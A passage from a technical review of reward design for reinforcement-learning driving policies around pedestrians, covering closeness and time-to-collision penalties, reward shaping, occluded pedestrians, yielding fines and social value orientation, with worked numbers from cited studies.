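Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, use the squared form and divide it by distance:

$$\text{closeness penalty per step} = \frac{\zeta v_t^2}{d_t + \epsilon}$$

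Here $d_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian, $\zeta$ is a weight and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Hitting the pedestrian adds a fixed collision penalty. Both penalties apply only while the flag $c_t$ marks the scene as risky. If a car approaches at constant speed, its total closeness penalty is proportional to that speed, and it incurs no penalty while stopped.

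Even the squared form ignores where people are going. A pedestrian walking away along the pavement counts as much as one at the same distance who is about to step into the road.

### A penalty for low time to collision

Time to collision does take movement into account. A typical penalty starts when it falls below a threshold $T$ and grows as it approaches zero:

$$r_t = -w \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}_t}{T}\right)$$

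A person walking away no longer triggers the penalty. Neither does a person standing at the kerb, because the car is on course to drive past them and so the time to collision has no finite value.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and a person steps out 12 metres ahead. The time to collision immediately drops to 1.2 seconds. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 4 m/s. At 8 m/s, it would have stopped 2.7 metres short of the person. To avoid the collision, the car had to slow to about 9.4 m/s before the person moved, while the penalty was still zero.

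Time to collision also hides differences in speed. It is 1.5 seconds both for a car 3 metres from a person at 2 m/s and for a car 21 metres away at 14 m/s. With the same delay and braking, the first needs 1.3 metres to stop and the second needs 23.3, so only the first can stop in time. A near miss can also go unpenalised. If the car clears the crossing half a second before the person reaches its lane, their predicted paths never put them in the same place at the same time.

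### A penalty for harsh braking

Braking penalties are meant to make the car slow down early and gently. Asodia and colleagues deduct an amount proportional to the square of the change in speed at each step:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = -\xi\,(v_t - v_{t+1})^2$$

Squaring the deceleration makes the total penalty smaller when braking is spread out. The penalty for a stop from 10 m/s is $6\xi$ at 6 m/s² and $2\xi$ at 2 m/s². This works against Chae and colleagues' penalty, which is larger when braking begins far from the pedestrian. A smoothness term penalizes a hard stop whether it was a necessary emergency stop or the result of braking carelessly late, so its weight has to stay small relative to the collision penalty.

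Vasquez and Farooq (2019), in *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset*, penalised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Their policy controls only the brake. Its reward is

$$r_t = -0.1\,v_t\,\mathbf{1}(\text{accident}) - 0.01\,v_t - 0.01\,a_t\,|j_t|$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\text{accident})$ is 1 in a step with an accident and 0 otherwise, $a_t$ is the strength of braking, from 0 to 1, and $j_t$ is the jerk. The simulated pedestrians replayed the movements of volunteers who had crossed a virtual road wearing headsets. Of 2,320 recorded crossings, 1,856 served for training and 464 for testing. The car started 160 metres away at 40 km/h, and an accident meant being within 3 metres of the pedestrian during the crossing.

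None of the three trained policies, including one trained without the jerk penalty, had an accident. Vasquez and Farooq expected this because the car always had ample time to stop. In the one example trip they show in detail, the jerk penalty halved the mean jerk. This suggests the penalty can smooth a stop, but the test was too easy to show whether smoother braking reduces safety.

The middle term was meant to encourage caution and to keep the car from gambling that it could pass before the pedestrian set off. Because the term is proportional to speed, it adds up to a penalty on distance, as in the second row of the table, so passing the pedestrian at 40 km/h is penalised no more than passing at 10 km/h. If the car makes a decision every tenth of a second, the penalty for driving the full 160 metres is 16 points, while the penalty for an accident at the initial speed is 1.1. No term rewards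 progress, and a complete stop ends the episode, so the reward favours stopping almost at once, far from the pedestrian.

### A penalty for needless slowness

A designer can balance caution with a charge for delay. Suppose the car loses $c$ points per second of travel and pays the squared closeness penalty $k v^2$ per second inside the zone. Its total loss over $L$ metres is

$$L\left(\frac{c}{v} + k v\right)$$

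which is smallest at $v = \sqrt{c/k}$. With a delay charge of 1 point per second and the squared penalty from the table ($k = 0.01$), the best speed is 10 m/s. To bring it down to 4 m/s, the designer has to raise $k$ to 0.0625. This calculation takes a minute and replaces a good deal of trial and error.

A reward for each metre of progress doesn't provide the same balance, because crossing the zone earns the same reward at any speed, while the closeness penalty keeps falling as the car slows. Only discounting or a time limit then discourages crawling.

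A penalty for delay also penalises waiting for a good reason. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies in CARLA, addresses this by separating places where the car must stop from places where it must go. At a red light or stop sign, the method penalises speeds above 0.1 m/s. Where the car should go, the method penalises speeds below 2 m/s only if the path ahead is clear. Both rules concern traffic lights and stop signs, not pedestrians. To use the second rule near people, a designer would have to treat the path as blocked when someone is waiting at the kerb. Otherwise, the car would lose points for giving way before the person had stepped into the road.

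Chen and colleagues tested these two rules only as part of the whole corrective reward, which also covers collisions and leaving the road or route. Adding that reward raised the share of successful test routes from 48.2% to 50.5% for one of their policies.

A reward can produce driving speeds very different from those people choose. Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments*, trained a policy for streets that cars and pedestrians share without lanes or clear priority. "Free energy" refers to a theory of how brains handle surprise. The policy's network gives more weight to pedestrians who are close, approaching fast or moving unexpectedly. Dang and colleagues used 78 encounters between a car and three pedestrians, recorded in Hamburg, with 77% for training and the rest for testing.

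| Driver | Average speed | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 4.470 m/s | 6% |
| Same policy without the risk weighting | 4.035 m/s | 11% |
| Earlier policy used for comparison | 4.137 m/s | 17% |
| Recorded human drivers | 2.924 m/s | 0% |

The full policy drove 53% faster than the human drivers, under a speed cap of 6 m/s. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the reward structure, which encouraged the policy to keep its speed high whenever it detected no immediate collision risk. The collision figures don't support their claim that the higher speed was an advantage that did not compromise safety. The human drivers hit nobody, and the test set of about 18 encounters is too small to rank the policies, since a 6% collision rate means one collision and 17% means three.

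One of their examples shows where the extra speed comes from. A pedestrian stopped to let the car go, but the human driver also stopped and waited until the person had crossed. In the simulated version, the policy slowed from about 4.0 to 3.1 m/s and passed behind the first two pedestrians. Dang and colleagues describe the policy's driving as free of unnecessary stops. A reward that penalises slowness implies a judgement about whether the human driver's stop was unnecessary, but the paper prints no reward formula, so readers can't check what this one implies.

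Slowing down has drawbacks besides delay. Cherubini, Papini and colleagues (2023) found in *Energy Costs of Safe Speed Policies in a Pedestrian-crossing Scenario* that briefly reducing speed near pedestrians lowers the risk of accidents but uses significantly more energy. A powertrain that recovers energy while braking can compensate for this, so energy use is a weak argument against slowing down an electric car.

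### Signals that leave the best policy unchanged

Many of these terms are reward shaping, because they score a behaviour, such as keeping a distance, rather than an outcome. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, and arguably in two more. Of the eight of those 13 that they examined in detail, none stated which terms were shaping and which measured outcomes, and none discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Shaping can easily backfire around people. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

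There is one form of shaping that cannot do this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the change in potential to the reward at each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The policy that was best under the original reward is still best under the new one. When the extra rewards are added up over a trip of $N$ steps, the potential gained at each step cancels against the potential subtracted at the next, which leaves

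$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the trip started, not on how the car drove, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

For example, let the potential be −2 inside the 20-metre zone and 0 outside. Ignoring discounting, the car loses 2 points when it enters and regains them when it leaves, at any speed. The car never regains points lost to the flat closeness penalty, and the total penalty depends on how long it stays in the zone, so it loses 3 more points at 4 m/s than at 10 m/s. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance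 in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

A more useful potential would be $-v^2/(d + \epsilon)$, which is low when the car is fast and close. At 10 metres from a person, slowing from 10 to 4 m/s would earn about 8 points at once, whereas without shaping the benefit appears only in the rare trips where someone steps out. This advantage is temporary, because the potential is close to zero for any car once the person is far behind. Driving away from that 10-metre point earns about 10 points for a car that stayed at 10 m/s, but only about 1.6 for the slowed car. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero after a collision, the shaping changes the collision penalty.

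This guarantee also limits potential-based shaping, which can help a policy discover that slowing down is worthwhile but cannot make it worthwhile if the rest of the reward does not. A designer who wants the car to pass people more slowly than the collision penalty alone would justify, perhaps because a fast pass frightens them, has to include that effect in the main reward. A closeness penalty that rises with speed is a reasonable measure of it. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the main reward and the shaping separately and reporting the return with and without the shaping.

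### Pedestrians the car cannot see

Suppose a parked van leaves the car only 15 metres of clear road before the point where a hidden person could step out. The car takes $\tau = 0.5$ seconds to respond and brakes at $b = 6$ m/s². To stop within $s$ metres, its speed has to satisfy

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le s$$

so the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bs} - b\tau$$

With 15 metres of clear road, the limit is about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). A car driving at 50 km/h would still be going about 35 km/h when it reached the person. If the clear road shrinks to 5 metres, the limit falls to 5.3 m/s (19 km/h).

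A penalty based on distance or time to collision with visible people gives the policy no signal while a pedestrian is hidden. By the time the person appears, the car's speed has already determined whether it can stop in time. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) shows the same failure in a simulated car with a conventional controller that did not account for hidden pedestrians. The car went back up to speed and narrowly missed one.

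A large enough collision penalty can in principle make slowing down worthwhile. Driving a 30-metre stretch at 10.7 m/s instead of 13.9 m/s takes about 0.63 seconds longer. If each second is worth 1 point, the penalty has to exceed 63 points if someone steps out in 1 of 100 approaches, and 6,300 points if someone steps out in 1 of 10,000. The policy also has to learn to slow down from very few collisions. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared rewards in a setting where the hidden road users were vehicles. A policy trained with a collision-based reward usually drove fast and then stopped suddenly, while a policy whose reward included safety gaps slowed down only in risky situations and was more stable in training.

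A dense alternative sets the target speed to $v_{\max}$, calculated from the length of road the car can see is clear. This gives feedback on every approach, whether or not anyone is behind the van. But it can be very restrictive. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances, may require less than 10 km/h near places where a pedestrian could be hidden. With the delay and braking assumed above, a car at 10 km/h stops in about 2 metres, but it takes 72 seconds to pass 200 metres of parked vans, compared with 14 seconds at 50 km/h.

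How much the policy should slow down depends on how likely it is that a person is hidden from view. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) makes that probability an explicit setting in a planner that calculates its actions rather than learning a policy. The study varied this setting along with the reward for staying close to 50 km/h and the penalty for braking and accelerating, then compared mean speed, collisions and emergency braking. A learned policy has no such setting, so its caution depends on how often people step out during training.

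Rosati Papini, Plebe and colleagues (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enacting Cautious Behaviours in Autonomous Driving System*, used reinforcement learning to find the target speed. Their network outputs a speed limit low enough for emergency braking to succeed if a distracted pedestrian crosses without warning. An existing driving system handles the rest of the driving, so the network doesn't have to learn it. They trained the network in simulation and transferred it to a real vehicle. This shows that such a network can run in a real car, but not that it reduces collisions on real roads.

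Asodia and colleagues look for warning signs in the camera image. Their flag $c_t$ depends on the combined risk from a pedestrian on the road, a zebra crossing partly blocked from view, and a pedestrian who has just vanished from view. When the risk passes a threshold, the closeness penalty switches on and the reward for speed switches off. As they describe it, the vanished-pedestrian cue lasts for only one time step, although a person may stay hidden behind a van for several seconds.

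They used this reward to score 100 recorded trips in CARLA and trained policies on the recordings alone. They then ran each policy 100 times at a crossing that a large van hid from view. With the heaviest pedestrian traffic, the results differed sharply between the three training methods, although all three used the same reward and recordings.

| Training method | Success | Collision | Ran out of time |
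|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Behavioural proximal policy optimisation | 91% | 9% | 0% |

Conservative Q-learning lowers its value estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings, which may explain why that car so often failed to get through. A designer who saw only that car's results might have blamed the reward for the over-caution and weakened the closeness penalty, which would have had bad consequences under the third method.

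The benefit of the reward itself is less clear. Asodia and colleagues also trained policies on recordings in which half the trips had a reward of zero throughout. In the same test, implicit Q-learning then succeeded in 89% of trips with no collisions, but 100 trips are too few to distinguish this from 91%. In the one trip they trace in detail, the flag switched on when the car detected both the blocked crossing and a pedestrian already on the road. The car then braked sharply, so this trip doesn't show it slowing down before anyone is visible.

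The flag was also compared with a person's judgement on 1,315 images from real roads. It was on in 28.9% of the images the person had marked unsafe and 23.6% of those marked safe, so it barely distinguished the two. The person was not always right, and in one image had overlooked a pedestrian almost entirely hidden by a road sign. But the flag also missed a clearly visible pedestrian crossing the road, possibly because it misclassified the road markings under the pedestrian's feet as something other than road. The flag does not use people's walking direction or speed.

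## Making the policy yield at crossings

A car can slow down near pedestrians and still drive past without yielding to them. It incurs no collision penalty as long as it hits nobody, even if it leaves someone waiting at the kerb. Without a reward term for yielding, the car stops only when the other reward terms happen to favour stopping.

### Yielding without a reward for it

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, measured how often this happens in a policy they hope to deploy in Tartu, Estonia. They trained it in self-play on a map of the city, with 32 vehicles at a time, from bicycles to buses, and simulated pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths. The reward has terms for waypoints reached, collisions, leaving the road, red lights, harsh acceleration, lane position, heading and keeping above 2.5 m/s, but none for giving way to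 pedestrians.

The test used 64 scenes in which a pedestrian waits beside a marked crossing. The same scenes were then rerun with the pedestrian walking across, and the car's behavior was judged by eye.

| Pedestrian | What the car did | Share of scenes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Stopped | 39% | 28–51% |
| Walking | Stopped before the crossing | 14% | 8–25% |
| Walking | Passed behind the person | 71% | 59–81% |
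| Walking | Drove across in front of the person | 15% | 9–26% |

The ranges in the last column account for chance in a sample of 64 scenes, but not for differences between training runs, since all the scenes used one trained policy. During training, the weight on each reward term varied at random from vehicle to vehicle, and the policy received these weights as inputs. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum, so these results come from the policy at its most averse to collisions.

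The car stopped less often for walking pedestrians than for waiting ones, and the difference is too large to be chance. This is probably because a walking person soon clears the lane, so the car can aim for the space behind them, whereas someone at the kerb might set off at any moment.

Collision counts don't show that the car cuts in front of about one in seven people walking over a crossing. On three sets of CARLA routes, the same policy hit one pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just in front of the car.

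Road markings had no visible effect either. In 63 further scenes, two cars met at a junction or roundabout where one had a stop line. The car with the stop line gave way in only 41% of the scenes. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

A penalty can also fail if the car can drive around the place where it applies. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84% came from a mismatch between CARLA's rule and the one used in training. In the other 16%, the car moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light. This avoided the training penalty, which applied only to crossing the stop line, because the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. They suggest also penalizing the car for driving through the junction while the light is red. A yielding penalty tied to a line or a zone should be checked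 for the same loophole.

### What counts as yielding

Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, which puts the yielding rate for walking pedestrians at 85%. If only stops count, the rate for the same drives is 14%. They also say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded to another vehicle at a stop line.

Traffic codes differ on when the duty to yield begins and on what the driver then has to do.

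| Code | Person waiting at a marked crossing | Person on the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (Highway Code, zebra crossings) | Drivers should give way | Drivers must give way |
| Germany (StVO) | Drivers must let anyone cross who recognisably wants to | Drivers must approach at moderate speed and wait if necessary |
| Washington State | No duty to stop until the person enters the crossing | Drivers must stop while the person is on the car's half of the road or within one lane of it |

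In the Tartu scenes, the car drove past 61% of the waiting pedestrians. Driving past a waiting pedestrian would break the law in Germany if the person clearly wanted to cross, go against official advice in Britain, and be legal in Washington State. Washington does forbid passing behind someone who is still within one lane of the car's half of the road. A designer therefore can't write one yielding term for every country.

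A car may be able to yield just by slowing down. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) notes that a car that yields early and gently may be able to speed up again without stopping. A policy rewarded only for complete stops would learn to stop even when slowing down is enough, which wastes time.

With a half-second delay and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs about 22 metres to stop. If someone reaches the kerb 10 metres ahead, a penalty for not yielding would punish the car for something it could not do comfortably. The designer can waive the penalty when the car is too close to stop, and calculate the stopping distance from the speed the car should have been doing, such as the target speed near people described in the previous section. If the calculation used the car's actual speed, the stopping distance would rise to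 about 40 metres at 14 m/s, so a faster car would be exempt more often and the policy could avoid the duty to yield by speeding up.

Passing behind a pedestrian is safe only while the person keeps walking. Someone who turns back for a dropped glove walks into the car's path. A better test of yielding may be whether the pedestrian had to slow down, stop or step back. This test requires simulated pedestrians who react to cars, but the ones in the Tartu scenes follow fixed paths.

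### A fine for failing to yield

The most direct way to make a car yield is to deduct points when it doesn't. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) did this in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, using a simulation of a zebra crossing in Leeds. They trained a driver policy and a pedestrian policy together to reproduce how people behave. The driver receives $40 - 0.5t$ points for getting past the crossing after $t$ seconds, and loses 40 for a collision and 30 for not yielding.

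Each second of waiting costs the driver 0.5 points, so the fine outweighs any wait shorter than

$$\frac{30}{0.5} = 60 \text{ seconds}$$

Discounting shortens the wait beyond which driving through earns more reward than yielding, because waiting also postpones the 40 points. Wang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995 per step. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, the threshold would be about 21 seconds. One person crosses a single lane in far less time, but a steady stream of people leaving a station could take longer.

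The penalty applies once, when the car first comes within 5 metres of the crossing, if the pedestrian is then within 3 metres of the kerb and within 2 metres of the crossing, measured along the road. This rule is easy to program but doesn't accurately detect failures to yield. A car that stops 4 metres short to let the person cross loses the same 30 points as one that drives straight through. The penalty also applies when the person is only chatting beside the crossing and isn't about to cross.

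The rule can also reward speeding up. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is 4 metres from the kerb, so the rule will apply to them in 0.7 seconds, and the car is 7 metres short of its own 5-metre zone. At 8 m/s, the car enters the zone after the rule starts to apply and is penalised. At 10 m/s, it enters before then and avoids the penalty, although it has accelerated towards someone approaching a crossing. A designer could prevent this by predicting where the pedestrian will be when the car reaches the crossing, and applying the penalty only if the car then drives over the crossing.

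Wang and colleagues also gave their simulated people human limits. The driver and pedestrian each see the other's position with an error that grows with distance, and the pedestrian sees the car less sharply when looking elsewhere. The pedestrian can change speed only from one step to the next and is penalized for the effort. The driver's acceleration moves gradually towards its intended value. Wang and colleagues trained versions with and without these limits to find out which mattered, and compared each version with 34 recorded six-second encounters. They also trained a network to copy the recordings.

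| Version | Mismatch with recorded behaviour | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m |
| Limited vision | 3.28 | 4.60 m |
| Limited movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m |
| Copying the recordings | 3.92 | 5.92 m |

The version with both limits matched people best. Wang and colleagues fitted and scored all the versions on the same encounters, but the ranking stayed the same when they held back a third of the data for testing.

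The same penalty led to very different driving, which is the more useful finding for reward design. Without limits on movement, the pedestrian could dash across freely and always went first, so the car never had to yield. With limits on movement alone, the driver braked earlier and harder than real drivers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this driver was too confident in its predictions of the pedestrian and braked to avoid the penalty. When its vision was also noisy, it braked more gently.

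Even the best version usually let the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real driver had not. The penalty may therefore make a car yield more often than Leeds drivers do, which would suit an automated car but makes the simulation less realistic. The study included no version without the penalty, so it's unclear how much of the yielding the penalty caused.

### A reward for correct stops

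A designer can also reward the car for necessary stops and penalise it for unnecessary ones. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, did this for a simulated car whose passengers can ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. The road has two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing without lights. The car gains 2 points for correctly stopping at a red light or for a pedestrian, and loses 10 for failing to stop or for stopping without a reason. It loses 50 for a collision.

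Braoui and colleagues first penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or crossing. With a long distance, the car stopped too early. With a shorter one, it learned to break the rule without being penalised. They don't explain how, but the length of the time step may have played a part. The car makes one decision per second, so at 10 m/s it travels 10 metres between decisions and could pass over a zone shorter than that.

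They replaced the distances with a *virtual lead vehicle*. Whenever a light turns yellow or red, or the system detects a pedestrian, the simulator places an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line. The car then treats the crossing like the back of a queue and slows down as it would behind any stationary vehicle. The reward already contains a penalty for low time to collision with the vehicle ahead:

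$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{2}\right) \quad \text{when TTC is below 2 seconds}$$

At 10 m/s the penalty begins 20 metres from the line. It reaches 1.4 points at 10 metres and 2.8 at 5 metres. A car that has slowed to 5 m/s by the 10-metre mark incurs no penalty there. The virtual vehicle is in the car's own lane, unlike a person standing at the kerb, so this penalty applies before the person has moved.

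The policy learns how to stop from the virtual vehicle, but a hand-written rule determines when it should stop, so mistakes in that rule carry over directly into the car's driving. If the detector counted only people already on the road, the car would lose 10 points for stopping for someone waiting at the kerb, because the stop would be treated as unnecessary.

The point values can also encourage the wrong behavior. In fast mode, the car also earns up to 3 points per second for speed. If the reward for a correct stop accrues every second and the penalty for driving through applies once, waiting $n$ seconds earns $2n$ points, while driving through and continuing at the speed limit earns $3n - 10$. Ignoring discounting and the risk of a collision, driving through earns more if the person needs over 10 seconds to get clear. In comfort mode, the speed reward is at most 1.5 points per second,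 so on an open road the car earns more by waiting at an occupied crossing than by driving, and it gains from every extra second the person spends there. Rewarding each stop once, or suspending the loss of reward for delay while someone crosses, would avoid both problems.

Braoui and colleagues tested the fast and comfort policies on 25 trips each, and neither had a collision. With so few trips, the true collision rate could be as high as 11%. They don't report how often the car yielded, so the evidence for the virtual vehicle is their account of what went wrong without it.

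### Counting the pedestrian's time

A fine treats yielding as a rule, whatever the person gains from it. The alternative is to include the pedestrian's interests in the reward and let the policy weigh them against its own. Psychologists measure how much weight someone gives to other people's welfare with an angle called *social value orientation*. In a reward function it becomes

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,U_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,U_{\text{other}}$$

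At $\varphi = 0°$ the reward includes only the car's interests, at 90° only the other person's, and at 45° both equally. Suppose yielding delays the car by 3 seconds and saves the pedestrian 5. Yielding gives the higher reward when $5\sin\varphi > 3\cos\varphi$, or $\tan\varphi > 0.6$, so the angle must be above about 31°. If the pedestrian walks slowly and delays the car by 12 seconds, but still saves 5, the angle must be above about 67°. A car set to 45° would therefore yield to a brisk walker but not to someone crossing slowly with a walking frame.

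Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, trained policies with this kind of reward on a straight road with one pedestrian. The car's own part of the reward consists of −100 for a collision, 40 for reaching the end of the road and a speed term of −4 that encourages it to finish quickly. The pedestrian's part is

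$$r_p = k_p\,\sigma(D)\,v_p$$

where $v_p$ is the pedestrian's speed towards the far side, $k_p$ sets the scale, and $\sigma(D)$ shrinks towards zero as the distance $D$ between car and pedestrian shrinks, so that the car gains little by stopping right beside someone. The car receives this reward only while the pedestrian wants to cross and is ahead of it.

Because $r_p$ is proportional to walking speed, its sum over a crossing is proportional to the distance walked. Apart from discounting and the distance weight, the car receives the same total reward whether the person strolls or runs across. The term therefore rewards the car for letting the person go first, but hardly depends on how much time that saves them or whether they felt hurried.

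More seriously, the collision penalty is in the car's own part of the reward, so it shrinks as the angle grows. The penalty is 100 points at 0° but only 17 at 80°, since $\cos 80°$ is about 0.17. The policy designed to be the most considerate therefore has the smallest penalty for hitting someone. The designer should keep the collision penalty outside the blend, at full strength for every angle.

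In Crosato and colleagues' simulation, a pedestrian decides whether to cross by comparing the time until the car arrives with the time needed to get across. This comparison helps determine a "motivation" value between 0 and 1, which also falls if the car accelerates. The pedestrian sets off when the value exceeds 0.3. With their settings and a 3-metre lane, a person on the car's side of the road is close to that threshold when the car is 20 metres away at a steady 10 m/s. If the car slows to 8 m/s, motivation rises towards 0.66 and the person crosses. The car can therefore encourage the pedestrian to cross by braking or discourage them by accelerating. The model's crossing decisions were consistent with those of volunteers in two earlier experiments.

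Every policy trained with this cautious pedestrian came out aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. The pedestrian rarely stepped in front of a moving car, so the policy seldom received the reward for letting someone cross and never learned that braking would earn it. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crosses, for the first half of training and the cautious one for the second. Changing the angle would not have had the same effect, because the policy would still have had too little experience of pedestrians crossing in front of it.

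Two training methods each produced one policy at 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. Each of the ten policies then drove 1,000 test trips with the normal pedestrian and 1,000 with one who ignored the car, and none hit anyone. In the example trips, the car at 0° accelerated to keep the pedestrian from crossing, while the car at 80° slowed early and let them cross. The closest distance between car and pedestrian grew with the angle.

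The lack of collisions is only limited evidence of safety. The cars can brake at no more than 0.3 g, about 3 m/s², and from 15 m/s, the highest starting speed, a car needs 38 metres of a 60-metre road to stop, so the trips can't have included many people stepping out close in front of a fast car. Even so, all the policies avoided collisions while treating pedestrians very differently, which supports measuring yielding separately from safety.

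Crosato (2023), in *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, extended the method to junctions with several vehicles and a pedestrian. The reward now counted every nearby road user, with less weight for those further away, and their interests included avoiding collisions. With more people to let past, a car could stand still and go on collecting reward for its courtesy, so Crosato added a penalty for running out of time. These are the results on the two junction layouts used in training:

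| Angle | Completed | Collision | Ran out of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 85% | 15% | 0% | 9.1 s |
| 20° | 88% | 9% | 3% | 12.2 s |
| 50° | 91% | 9% | 0% | 15.3 s |
| 80° | 62% | 12% | 26% | 30.0 s |

At 50° the car did better than a purely selfish one, but at 80° it failed to get through on a quarter of trips, even with the new penalty. The exact best angle is uncertain because Crosato trained only one policy per angle and the results don't change smoothly. For example, the collision rate at 10° was 20%, higher than at 0°. Collisions were common at every angle, and Crosato concludes that the policy needs a separate safety layer.

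Other papers apply social value orientation to traffic between vehicles. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses it in a reward for joining a motorway. *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023) estimates the angle from recorded driving and penalises the car for departing from it, so the designer doesn't have to choose a value. Estimating the angle this way could also work at pedestrian crossings, although it would copy the habits of drivers who don't give way.

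### Whether yielding invites people to step out

People may learn to walk out in front of a car that always yields. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, argue that pedestrians then claim priority every time and the car stops making progress. They propose a remedy from game theory, in which the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between going slowly and going fast as they approach each other. The car becomes more likely to yield as the gap closes, but there is always a small chance that it won't, which gives the pedestrian a reason to hold back.

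Soni and Fox tried this with a real vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, an operator on board could cut the power, and the volunteers had to take small steps. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The model fitted the volunteers' choices best if they would accept only 3 seconds of delay to avoid getting in the vehicle's way. A person would surely accept a longer delay to avoid being run over, and Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers trusted the operator or were only avoiding discomfort.

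The experiment shows that people negotiate with a slow vehicle, but it did not test whether generous yielding makes them bolder, because no group faced a vehicle that always yielded. The most relevant evidence comes from the volunteers involved in three emergency stops, who said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the operator's protection.

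Surveys and virtual-reality experiments also suggest that people are more willing to cross when they expect a car to yield. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 589 people in China, which found that those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* reports that people were more willing to cross when a vehicle signalled that it would yield. At a marked crossing, the signal is meant to have this effect. People who walk onto a zebra crossing because they expect cars to stop are using it correctly, and a car that occasionally doesn't yield there in order to discourage them is breaking the law. The objection is stronger away from crossings, where the car may have priority and someone who expects it to stop may step out too late.

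### Matching the reward to the crossing

When someone is already on a marked crossing, a penalty for failing to yield is the best fit. The law gives that person priority however slowly they walk, and the penalty can be large enough to outweigh any ordinary wait, whereas social value orientation would make their priority depend on how long they delay the car. Adding the virtual lead vehicle helps because it gives the policy feedback throughout the approach.

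Waiting pedestrians are harder to handle because the car has to predict whether they want to cross. Each reward design implies a different threshold for how likely that must be before the car should stop. Suppose a stop takes 3 seconds and would save 5 seconds for a person who wants to cross.

| Design | Stopping pays if the chance that the person wants to cross exceeds |
|---|---|
| Fine of 30, delay charge of 0.5 per second | 5% |
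| Correct stop +2, needless stop −10, failure to yield −10 | 45% |
| Social value orientation of 45° | 60% |

The first row divides the 1.5 points lost by stopping by the 30-point fine. The second row omits the reward for speed, which would raise the threshold if included. A 5% threshold suits the German rule but would make the car stop for people at a bus stop beside the crossing. Cutting the fine to 7.5 points would raise the threshold to 20%, but the car would then wait no more than 15 seconds for people who were crossing. The designer can separate the decision to stop from the decision to keep waiting by suspending the delay charge while anyone is on the crossing. The fine then affects only how readily the car stops for someone at the kerb.

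Where there is no marked crossing and the car has priority, yielding is a courtesy, and the policy can reasonably decide whether to yield by weighing the two parties' time against each other. Social value orientation suits this case, provided the collision penalty is kept out of the weighting. The policy still needs the signals for slowing down, since people also cross when the car is not yielding. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated car shared the road with 12 pedestrians, some of whom crossed away from the marked crossings. Crossings away from the markings made up 13% of the total but 62% of the collisions, so each was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as one at a marked crossing. Within 3 metres of these pedestrians, the car travelled 2.65 m/s faster than it did near people on marked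 crossings.

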